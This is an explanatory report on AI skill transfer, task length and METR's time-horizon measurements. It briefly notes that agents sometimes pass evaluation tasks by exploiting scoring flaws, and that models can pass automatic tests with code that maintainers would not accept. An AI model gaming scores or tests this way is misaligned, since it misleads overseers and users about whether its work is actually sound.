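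These are small changes within one game, not moves to a different subject, and the rise from 11.5 to 15 per cent is modest. The title also overstates the difference between imitation and reinforcement learning. Chu and colleagues needed a round of imitation first, because without it the model did not follow the required format well enough for reinforcement learning to work. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested the same card game and a box-pushing puzzle. They traced much of imitation's failure to generalise to training prompts that never varied, which had taught the model to ignore the stated rules. With varied prompts and examples of worked reasoning, imitation did as well as reinforcement learning or better. The range of the training examples seems to matter at least as much as the method.

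In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied transfer between less similar tasks. They tested more than 20 reasoning-tuned open-weight models on mathematics, on other reasoning tasks such as science and coding, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. Their index divides a model's relative gain in another field by its relative gain in mathematics. If training lifts a mathematics score from 40 to 50 (25 per cent) and a science score from 60 to 66 (10 per cent), the index is 40 per cent. A negative index means that the model improved at mathematics but got worse at the other field.

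Most of the models that did well at mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other fields. But these models differed in many ways besides their training method, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They trained two versions of Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, one by imitating a larger model's solutions and the other by reinforcement learning on the correctness of the final answer. The version trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other fields, while the version trained by imitation often lost general abilities.

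### Why imitation and reinforcement learning might differ

Reinforcement learning and imitation push a model in different directions even if they favour the same answers. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly by method A 30 per cent of the time and by method B 1 per cent of the time, and gets it wrong the other 69 per cent. Under reinforcement learning, it tries the problem many times and is rewarded for its successes, most of which use method A. It ends up using the two methods in roughly the same proportions as before, but without the errors. If it instead imitates a teacher whose solutions all use method B, it shifts towards a method it rarely used.

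The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, quantifies this. The divergence is −ln(0.31), or about 1.2, if the model gives only correct answers and keeps them in their old proportions, and −ln(0.01), or about 4.6, if it moves entirely to method B. No model that always gets the problem right can have a divergence below 1.2, so reinforcement learning tends towards the nearest solution. A larger shift is also more likely to disturb the model's performance on every other task, because all tasks use the same weights.

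Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this idea in *RL's Razor*. Across training methods, a model's divergence from the original model on the new task predicted how much it forgot of its old ones. In a small artificial task where they could work out which correct answers lay nearest to the original model, a model trained to imitate those answers forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning. This suggests that staying close to the original model protects old skills, and that reinforcement learning is one way to stay close.

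That explains why a model keeps its other abilities, but not why they would improve. A plausible reason is that rewarding correct results strengthens habits that help in many fields, such as checking a step or abandoning a failed approach. Chu and colleagues have some evidence for this. Their model gained 6 percentage points on the changed card game when it could check and revise an answer up to ten times during training, but half a point when it had one attempt.

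Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) report what looks like transfer of this kind in *Play to Generalize*. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on simple games such as Snake. Its scores on illustrated mathematics problems rose, although this training contained no mathematics.

Some such gains may come from training that brings out abilities the model already had from pre-training. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, rewarded a Qwen mathematics model's answers at random. Its score on a standard set of problems still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when it was rewarded for correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so they can't have taught it any. The model already tended to work problems out in computer code, probably because of its pre-training, and the training made it do so more often. Llama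 and OLMo models, which lacked this tendency, did not gain in the same way. The same explanation may apply when a Qwen model improves at mathematics after training on something else, so experiments on other families of models would be more convincing evidence of transfer.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing coverage directly in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*. They assembled 92,000 problems in six fields and used them to train Qwen models with reinforcement learning. Training on other fields readily improved the models' performance in mathematics, coding and science, which are common on the web. The models needed training in the field itself to improve at logic puzzles, simulation and reasoning about tables, which are rarer on the web. Both sides of the debate can cite this result, because training in one field did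 help in another, but mostly when pre-training had already covered the second field well.

### Three views of what limits transfer

The ARC Prize Foundation argues that current AI reasoning works only when the model already has knowledge of the field and the task supplies exact feedback. This is because a reasoning model learns by attempting problems and keeping what works. If it lacks knowledge of the field, its attempts will almost never be good enough to keep, and without exact feedback there is no way to tell which attempts are.

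The experiments mostly fit these two conditions. Cheng and colleagues' results support the condition about knowledge. Exploit-writing meets both, since security research is public and it is clear whether a program has crashed. Carlini and colleagues' model worked in an isolated copy of the target, where it could run the program and test ideas repeatedly. The protein result fits less well, because the models could not find out whether a design would bind before the laboratory made it. However, they did have knowledge of the field, and a 10.9 per cent success rate is low for anyone who needs a particular design to work.

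The claim is also hard to refute, because whenever a model succeeds at something apparently new, a defender can reply that the knowledge must have been in the training data, and outsiders can't check. The foundation tries to avoid this problem in its own games by making prior knowledge as useless as possible. The condition about feedback is easier to test, because many tasks, such as writing a persuasive report, have plenty of examples on the web but no exact check. If models improved at these tasks as fast as at programming, the foundation would be wrong about feedback.

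Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". Sutskever gave the example of a model that fixes a bug but introduces a second one, then brings the first back when told about the second. Sutskever suspected that developers choose reinforcement learning tasks with benchmarks in mind, which would make scores rise faster than usefulness. Sutskever likened models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and beats one who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career.

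Sutskever concluded that people have a better way of learning than models, as well as a better starting point from evolution. He accepted that evolution, which counts as an enormous amount of earlier training, could explain people's advantage in sight and movement, because our ancestors needed both for hundreds of millions of years. It is a weaker explanation for mathematics and programming, because evolution cannot have prepared anyone for those in particular, and people still learn them from far fewer examples than models need.

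Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more optimistic in an interview with Patel in February 2026. He argued that the first GPT model was trained on a narrow collection of text and did not generalise well, and that models began to generalise when developers trained them on a broad sample of the web, as Radford and colleagues did with GPT-2. He thinks reinforcement learning is going through the same stages. It began with mathematics contests, moved on to programming and is now spreading to many other tasks, and he expects this breadth to lead to generalisation again.

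Amodei does not deny that models need more examples than a person does, but he has suggested that pre-training is something between evolution and an individual's learning, which would make the comparison with one person's schooling unfair. He and Sutskever are largely answering different questions. Sutskever is asking how much a learner gets out of each example, which is close to what Chollet's formula measures. Amodei is asking how far a system can get with as many examples as a laboratory can supply, and a system that learns little from each example might still end up able to do most jobs.

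The analogy with pre-training is imperfect because web text is broad without anyone planning it, as the stray French in GPT-2's data showed, while reinforcement learning covers only the tasks people have built. Moonshot's hundreds of domains are a lot by 2024 standards, but people still had to list them. However, reinforcement learning starts from a model that already has the breadth of the web, so it may need far fewer tasks than pre-training needed pages. The Kimi result gives some support to Amodei's view, since training across many domains coincided with a large gain in a skill whose own data Moonshot had cut back. The support would be stronger if the base model had not seen that data either.

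### The market for training environments

Laboratories' spending on training environments is indirect evidence about whether they believe skills transfer. An environment is a simulated setting with tasks and an automatic grader, such as a copy of an online shop in which a model has to process refunds. In September 2025 *The Information* reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. In a sceptical essay of December 2025, Patel argued that if models were about to learn on the job as people do, it would make little sense to teach them in advance how to use a web browser or a spreadsheet, since employers do not need a practice centre for each program a new employee will use.

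Amodei bases his reply on the historical argument. He argues that developers trained on the web to give models enough variety to form general skills, not to teach them each page, and that they buy environments mainly for the same reason. On this view, heavy spending is a sign that developers expect transfer, since without it they would have to buy an environment for every task in the economy.

Laboratories also have a commercial reason to buy training environments, even if their models generalise well. Suppose a model reaches 80 per cent on bookkeeping through transfer alone, and 95 per cent after training in a bookkeeping environment. Customers will pay a good deal for the difference, so a laboratory with a rival would buy the environment. Airlines similarly train experienced pilots on each new type of aircraft, which doesn't show that pilots can't generalise. Unlike pilots, who must each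 be trained, a model needs the training only once, because every copy then has the skill.

The spending argument therefore counts only against perfect transfer, under which extra environments would add nothing. Hardly anyone believes in perfect transfer, and the purchases are compatible with any weaker degree. A more useful test would measure how training on the environments affects performance on tasks outside them. A laboratory could set aside several fields, train successive versions of a model on 100, 200 and 400 environments from the remaining fields, and plot the scores on the fields it had set aside. If those scores kept rising, that would support Amodei's view. The laboratories may well have such curves already.

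Patel's argument is strongest for work that no training environment can cover. Much of what an employee learns is specific to one office, such as which supplier is always late, how a manager likes figures presented, and which of two databases to trust. Patel's example was a biologist who has to identify a particular kind of cell on microscope slides, which many people would call ordinary image recognition. Another laboratory will prepare its slides differently and need to identify something else. Building an environment for each of these tasks would rarely be profitable, so a model will have to learn them on the job, from a few examples and whatever corrections the people it works with have time to give.

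## Why are longer tasks a harder test of generalisation?

Learning on the job depends on how long a worker can keep making progress, since a new employee can take weeks to learn something like how one laboratory prepares its slides. Length is also much easier to measure than novelty, because a tester can time a skilled person doing the task. Long tasks tend to involve unfamiliar situations, but they don't have to, and researchers disagree about how well length can stand in for novelty.

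### Comparing systems with people on a time limit

*Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) proposes a measure based on task length. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly a system that matches people at most intellectual work. Ngo thought that a single threshold becomes less useful as systems approach it, and put a time limit into the definition instead. A t-AGI is a system that, on most cognitive tasks, beats most human experts who are given time t for each task.

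| Time limit for the expert | One of Ngo's examples |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Recognising the objects in a picture |
| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short passage |
| 1 hour | Diagnosing a patient |
| 1 day | Reviewing a scientific paper |
| 1 month | Founding a start-up |
| 1 year | Almost anything |

The last row covers almost everything because Ngo expects that people can nearly always split a longer project, such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem, into parts that don't require knowledge of the whole. The time limit applies only to the experts, so the system may take as long as it needs. In 2023, Ngo judged that existing systems were 1-second AGIs, close to 1-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from 1-hour AGIs.

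The word "most" in the definition obscures how uneven a system's abilities can be. A system may finish a calculation in moments that would take a person weeks, yet fail at a spatial puzzle that a person solves at a glance. Ngo claims that task length still predicts difficulty overall, mainly because a system moves further from its training data the longer it works.

### How a system's own actions make a task unfamiliar

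Suppose a developer trains a driving program on recordings of a careful driver who always keeps near the middle of the lane. The program steers slightly wrong and drifts towards the kerb. No recording shows what to do there, so the program is more likely to make another error, which takes it further from anything in the recordings. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) gives this as the standard account of compounding errors in programs that learn by imitation. The distribution shift comes entirely from the program's own actions, since the road has not changed.

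The number of steps a learner fails can grow with the square of the task's length, as *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains. Suppose a learner errs with probability ε at each of H steps and cannot recover after its first error. It makes that error at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and then fails that step and all later ones, H − t + 1 in total. With an error rate of one in a thousand, it fails 0.055 steps on average in a 10-step task and 4.9 in a 100-step task, about 90 times as many. If it could recover immediately after each error, it would fail only ten times as many steps in the longer task.

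A common remedy, DAgger, lets the program act, has the expert say what to do in the situations it reached, and adds the answers to the training data. Reinforcement learning has a similar advantage, because the model practises in situations its own actions produce. Neither method helps much where a mistake cannot be undone.

Language models learn by imitation during pre-training, and in a long task they keep reading their own earlier output. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's own mistakes mislead it. They gave models a list that paired common words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, answering without intermediate reasoning, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained an error.

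The researchers then rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors a model's history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models handled a long history of correct answers better, but not a history of wrong ones. However, Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong, so this form of drift isn't an unavoidable result of length.

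Agents doing more realistic work still make errors in clusters. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs, most of which had every step labelled correct or incorrect. In software engineering, 3.0 per cent of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4 per cent of those that followed a wrong one. For agents operating computers, the figures were 5.3 and 58.1 per cent. Some of this clustering would occur even if errors did not cause further errors, because hard tasks raise the error rate throughout a run.

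### What small error rates add up to

Errors also accumulate even when the steps get no harder. If a task has 100 steps, each succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and one failure causes the whole task to fail, the chance of success is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. Reaching 80 per cent would require each step to succeed about 99.8 per cent of the time.

The same arithmetic means that a small gain in reliability per step can let an agent complete much longer tasks. At 99 per cent reliability per step, an agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9 per cent, it has an even chance of completing 693. A test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point, although the agent could now complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. Sinha and colleagues argue that this is why short tests can give a false impression that progress is slowing.

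Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this reasoning to time instead of steps. Suppose an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate on a task of length t is then:

success = 2^(−t/h)

Here h is the agent's half-life, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Setting success to 0.8 gives t = 0.322h, so the agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour reaches 80 per cent on tasks of up to 19 minutes, and 99 per cent on tasks of up to 52 seconds.

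Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that can do a day's work can't always do two days' work. If it has a 50 per cent chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25 per cent chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

### When recovery breaks the model

The calculation assumes that any failed step ruins the task. If an agent fails at 1 per cent of steps but notices and repairs nine in ten of those failures, its chance of completing 100 steps is about 90 per cent, compared with 37 per cent without repairs. Such repairs lengthen the half-life but do not change the shape of the curve. The shape does change if the chance of repair depends on how much of the task remains, or if a final check can catch mistakes made hours earlier.

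People may recover in this way. In the data Ord used, they succeeded on about 50 per cent of tasks lasting an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would predict about 0.4 per cent at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives, but their success rate was still above 20 per cent. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but also that the data might combine people with different failure rates. Suppose half the people in a sample have a half-life of one hour and the other half have one of ten hours. Together they succeed on 72 per cent of one-hour tasks and 25 per cent of ten-hour tasks. A constant failure rate fitted to the one-hour result would predict only 4 per cent at ten hours, even though each person fails at a constant rate.

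Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate for AI agents too in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to their results. Under a constant rate, the 80 per cent time horizon would also be about a third as long as the 50 per cent one, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found it was between a quarter and a sixth as long. Ord concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on. But Zhao proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that such curves cannot show this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the agent's failure rate is constant, or rises, within every task.

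Rahman and colleagues collected more direct evidence by following individual runs. They found that after a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5 per cent of runs. Software agents did so 72 per cent of the time and computer-use agents 19 per cent, although the software agents' own reasoning usually missed the mistake. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since software tests reveal errors and confirm repairs. Recovery therefore depends partly on the task, and an agent's half-life in software may be a poor guide to its performance in work that has no such tests.

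Some failures don't resemble steady decay. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) notes that in Vending-Bench, the simulated vending-machine business, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a repetitive loop and rarely recovered. There was no clear link between these collapses and the fullness of the model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. A single half-life would average the collapsed runs with the sound ones, so it wouldn't accurately describe either kind.

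### Late feedback and scarce practice

Longer tasks are harder to make familiar through training, because an agent may make hundreds of decisions before it receives a single reward. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) points out that applying this reward to every decision does not reveal which ones mattered. A poor choice of strategy at the start may cause trouble only much later, and the training will then penalise the many sound decisions in between just as heavily.

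If the reward is all or nothing, the agent may learn nothing from a failure. In a common method, the agent attempts a task several times, and training favours the attempts that scored above the group's average. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) shows that the training signal disappears when every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. If an agent with a half-life of one hour makes eight attempts at a one-hour task, there is a 99 per cent chance that the group will contain both successes and failures. On an eight-hour task, Ord's formula gives each attempt a 0.4 per cent chance of success, so the chance that at least one of the eight succeeds is only about 3 per cent.

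Partial credit, such as a reward for the share of tests a program passes, can help. *Explore More, Drift Less* argues that rewarding only the final outcome can be enough if the agent explores more. Very long tasks also bring practical problems, such as attempts that reach their deadline unfinished (*QwenGyre*, 2026). If the trainer scores all of these as failures, an agent that had nearly finished gets the same reward as one that had hardly begun.

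Systems also get fewer attempts at long tasks during training. In the time one copy of a system takes to attempt a month-long task once, another could attempt a one-hour task about 720 times. Developers can run thousands of copies in parallel if the task can be simulated, but Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) that much valuable work can't be. A thousand agents can each receive an identical copy of a software project, but they can't all found the same company or fight the same election. An attempt at either may take years to produce a result, and nobody can rerun it with one decision changed.

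### The lidar objection

A month of work may also require knowledge that exists nowhere in the training data. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected to Ngo on these grounds in the comments on *Clarifying and predicting AGI*. Byrnes once helped design an unusual type of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and spent a month or two building a set of concepts for that one device. Afterwards, if a colleague suggested a laser with lower peak power, Byrnes could immediately list the consequences, even though the question had never come up.

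Byrnes compared the lidar research with summarising a 10,000-page book. Both tasks take a person about a month, but Byrnes expected language models to manage the summary soon and thought they would never manage the research without new algorithms. On this view, a task's difficulty for language models depends on how much new understanding the worker has to build, and the time the task takes a person is a poor guide to that difficulty.

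Ngo replied that the framework already covers the research, because a month of original lidar design is a one-month task and needs a 1-month AGI. Ngo considered it an unfair comparison to ask a system the questions that one expert has just spent a month studying. Ngo also doubted that the summary was so easy. A system might soon write a passable one, but a good expert with a month would explore many connected ideas in the book, and it would be much longer before a system could match that. Ngo accepted that systems would not become able to do all month-long tasks at once, and predicted only that these abilities would arrive closer together than people would otherwise expect.

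That concession makes the disagreement one of degree. It also makes task length a weaker measure of generalisation, because a system could finish many month-long tasks before it could do those that require new concepts. Byrnes's prediction that language models would never do original research of this kind now looks too strong as a general claim about research. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel cites AI's rapid progress in fields with checkable answers as a reason to expect superintelligence by 2030. But an exact check can guide a system through a new proof, and the lidar design had no comparable check.

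Byrnes put the objection more generally in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), which distinguishes keeping track of information from building new knowledge. A larger context window or better notes can help a model keep track of information. To examine building new knowledge, Byrnes imagines giving a model a textbook on a wholly unfamiliar science without changing its weights, and is confident that the model could not understand, criticise and extend the field. No experiment supports this prediction, but a laboratory could test a modest version by inventing a small field and writing a textbook on it.

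Optimists reply that a model might not need to change its weights if its context window could hold six months of work experience. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sholto Douglas of Anthropic expected a satisfying solution to learning on the job in 2026. In late November, Patel still argued in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities.

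### Would half-hour skills extend to longer tasks?

Ngo's rough guess was that t would grow tenfold every year and a half, which put coherent work over several days six or seven years away. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, accepted Ngo's measure but expected t to grow much faster. He argued that growth would start slowly and then accelerate. Once systems were very good at all tasks of about 2,000 seconds, or 33 minutes, he thought a little more scale and tuning would extend their skill to much longer tasks. He also thought these systems would be able to do part of AI research themselves, which would speed up progress further.

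The argument about transfer is plausible because half-hour tasks already use many of the skills that a long project needs, such as planning, checking results and abandoning a failed approach. If a system learns these skills in a general form, developers could train it mostly on short tasks and add a few long ones. Kokotajlo saw this as the source of a wider disagreement with forecasters such as Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano, who he thought expected systems to need a great deal of training on long tasks.

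Two years later, Kokotajlo wrote that the forecast was holding up well, since the length of task that systems could do was growing, plausibly at an accelerating rate. This trend supports the forecast more than the reason for it, because faster research, or more training on long tasks, would produce the same trend without any transfer from short tasks. A developer could distinguish between these explanations by training a model only on tasks of up to half an hour and testing it on tasks that take a day.

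Patel finds a hint of the opposite in a remark by Amodei, who said that a model trained with short contexts may do worse when it has to serve long ones. Patel admits that this may be reading too much into the remark. Amodei was talking about how much text a model reads, but an agent can work on a task for days while keeping its context short by summarising its progress.

### Separating length, novelty and dependent steps

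Length, novelty and the number of dependent steps often increase together, but one can increase without the others. A step is dependent if it uses the result of an earlier step, so a mistake in the earlier step can affect it too.

| Task | Time for a person | Novelty | Dependent steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling 10,000 ordinary photographs | Long | Low | Few |
| Adding 2,000 numbers to a running total | Long | Low | Many |
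| Solving a puzzle of an unfamiliar type | Short | High | Few |
| Designing an unusual lidar | Long | High | Many |

Failure at the photographs would suggest unreliability, failure at the puzzle would suggest poor generalisation, and failure at the lidar design could have either cause. Even keeping a running total is no longer a serious obstacle for strong models. Sinha and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in one go with at least 80 per cent accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432.

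A model's accuracy can fall as a task gets longer, even when the task is no more novel. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B chains of simple arithmetic in which each result fed into the next step. The model did each of 100 chains eight times with 24 steps and eight times with 48 steps, the first 24 of which were the same. It got those first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added just 144 tokens (the small units of text that models read).

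Zhao also tried to measure the effect of dependence by writing out the starting value of every step, so that no step relied on an earlier answer. Doubling the length then lowered success on the first 24 steps by 3.6 percentage points, compared with 9.5 points for the chained steps in the same experiment. Zhao called the comparison inconclusive because the model also no longer had to find each number in a list, and because its scores on the independent steps were almost perfect to begin with.

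## What do measurements on tasks from seconds to months show?

Zhao's arithmetic chains show the effect of task length in one small model. The broadest evidence on realistic work comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR expresses ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person needs, so a system with a two-hour horizon at a 50% success rate completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. METR finds that agents usually finish their successful tasks several times faster than people do.

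### How METR calculates a horizon

METR first measures how long people take to do each task. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task length is two hours. Some tasks have no reliable timings, so METR uses expert estimates or times from quality checks instead.

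These people are new to the project, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code would need less time.

To test an agent, METR adjusts the harness on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the agent six times on each task in a larger test set, about 1,000 runs in all. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and the reviewers correct those scores.

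Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 1 to near 0, to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of human time. The logarithm makes every doubling count equally, so going from one minute to two is the same distance as going from eight hours to 16. The curve can be written as:

success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 per cent horizon and β controls how steeply success falls with each doubling of t. At t = h the exponent is zero, so success is one half. Setting success to 0.8 gives an 80 per cent horizon of h × 2^(−1.386/β).

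For example, a forum post by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's 50 per cent horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80 per cent horizon as 25 minutes. The first is about 5.5 times the second, or 2.45 doublings, so β is 1.386 ÷ 2.45, about 0.57. The table compares the resulting curve with the curve from Ord's constant failure rate for an agent with the same 50 per cent horizon.

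| Time a person needs | Success on the logistic curve | Success at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 80% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 74% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 9% |

The logistic curve is flatter, with more failures on short tasks and more successes on long ones, partly because tasks of similar length vary greatly in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50 per cent horizon therefore reflects both which tasks a model can do and how reliably it does them.

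The time horizon is much shorter for someone who needs near-perfect reliability. The same curve would put GPT-5's 99 per cent horizon at about half a minute. METR doesn't publish horizons at that level, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### From two hours to a working week

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced the method in 2025, using two existing collections of tasks, RE-Bench and HCAST, and 66 new, shorter tasks. It found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. It estimated that if the trend carried over to real software work, AI systems would within five years be able to do many software tasks that take people a month.

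| Model | METR's estimate published | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | About 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

The figures for the two Claude models come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but within two months she decided that this was much too low. The last row comes from METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in *The Information* that the horizon is now doubling about every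 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the earlier rate.

The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to include the uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. An error in those times as large as the typical difference between one person and another would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent.

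If METR's workers were all twice as slow as they should have been, every model's horizon would double but the growth rate would stay the same. An error that changes with task length would be more serious, because it would also distort the growth rate. For example, if METR gave its long tasks to stronger people than its short ones, the long tasks would look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test for such an error without more data from METR.

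A doubling of the time horizon may also require different gains in skill at different points on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between two minutes and 30 minutes, then rose almost steadily. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models could cross the flat stretch with a modest gain in skill, which may explain some of the growth in earlier years, but current models are far beyond it.

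### Running out of long tasks

METR can find the task length at which an agent fails half the time only if its suite includes tasks the agent fails, and by early 2026 it had few left. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but the latest models could already do most of them.

The estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra pointed out that the suite contained only 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of these at least some of the time and four of them reliably. The task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent therefore depends on a handful of tasks, and the human times for many of those are guesses.

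Small choices in the analysis also start to matter. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had raised the estimated horizons of recent models by as much as a quarter. Estimates for earlier models changed less. In May, it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

The November update can report a horizon of about a week because it adds much longer tasks. Hiring several experts to spend a week or a month each on such tasks is expensive, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the human times for the new tasks as estimates. A horizon of a working week is plausible, given how fast the earlier figures were rising, but it is based less on timed human work than the two-hour horizons of 2025 were.

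### Horizons in other kinds of work

METR's suite consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR found similar exponential growth in other domains, but different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude, so a model could have a horizon of days in one occupation and minutes in another.

Differences in horizon length between kinds of task are weak evidence about transfer. Horizons are measured in the time people need, and people find a button on a screen in a second but take minutes over a long multiplication. Any system that isn't built like a person will therefore have a short horizon for the first and a long one for the second. Task suites also differ in how they obtain the human times. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies the method to unusual machine learning problems, uses a language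 model's estimates of how long a researcher would need without AI help. METR timed people, and let some of them use AI on the RE-Bench tasks, which would shorten the measured human times and therefore the horizons.

The amount of reasoning allowed also makes a large difference. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model when it had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. Its 50 per cent horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. The tasks differed from METR's, so the ratio of the two figures doesn't measure how much reasoning and tools contribute. Still, the figures show that a horizon depends on the harness and settings as well as the model. Even the unaided result was far above the same research group's earlier median forecast, which was that such horizons could pass seven minutes by 2028.

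Growth rates are more informative about transfer than levels are. Equal progress in every domain could come from either transfer or coverage, but progress that speeds up only where developers concentrate their training suggests coverage. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures of AI capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that this might not extend to work that is harder to check. Progress did not speed up on a fourth measure, on which models worked without external tools. Epoch AI noted that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on that setting, but also that about a year of earlier data was too little to detect a change with confidence.

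Training coverage explains this pattern better than broad transfer does, though the evidence is not decisive. Unlike other work, programming and mathematics let developers reward correct answers automatically in training and let an agent check its own work during the task. A model might apply the same general skill to a legal brief and still do worse because it has no way to check which draft is wrong. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need tasks that an agent can check for itself but that developers have not trained on.

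### Messier tasks

METR calls its tasks "cleaner" than most paid work. They are self-contained, their instructions are complete, and a program can score the result. Paid work more often involves working out what the client wants, dealing with other people and noticing when circumstances have changed. METR found in its original study that agents did worse on messier tasks.

The scoring method alone can greatly change the measured success rate. METR (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet work on real issues in software projects, and its code passed the maintainers' own tests on 38 per cent of them. Reviewers then examined 15 of the model's submissions by hand and judged that none could go into the project as it stood. Because the sample was so small, the true rate of acceptable submissions could have been almost one in five. The result still matters for transfer because developers also use automatic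 tests as a reward in training. A model can learn to pass tests without learning the rest of what a maintainer expects, such as clear documentation.

That model is from early 2025, and newer ones are much stronger, but a gap remains. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes results on tasks that its employees assigned to agents. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). Both kinds of task belong to AI engineering, so a single time horizon for "software" averages over very large differences.

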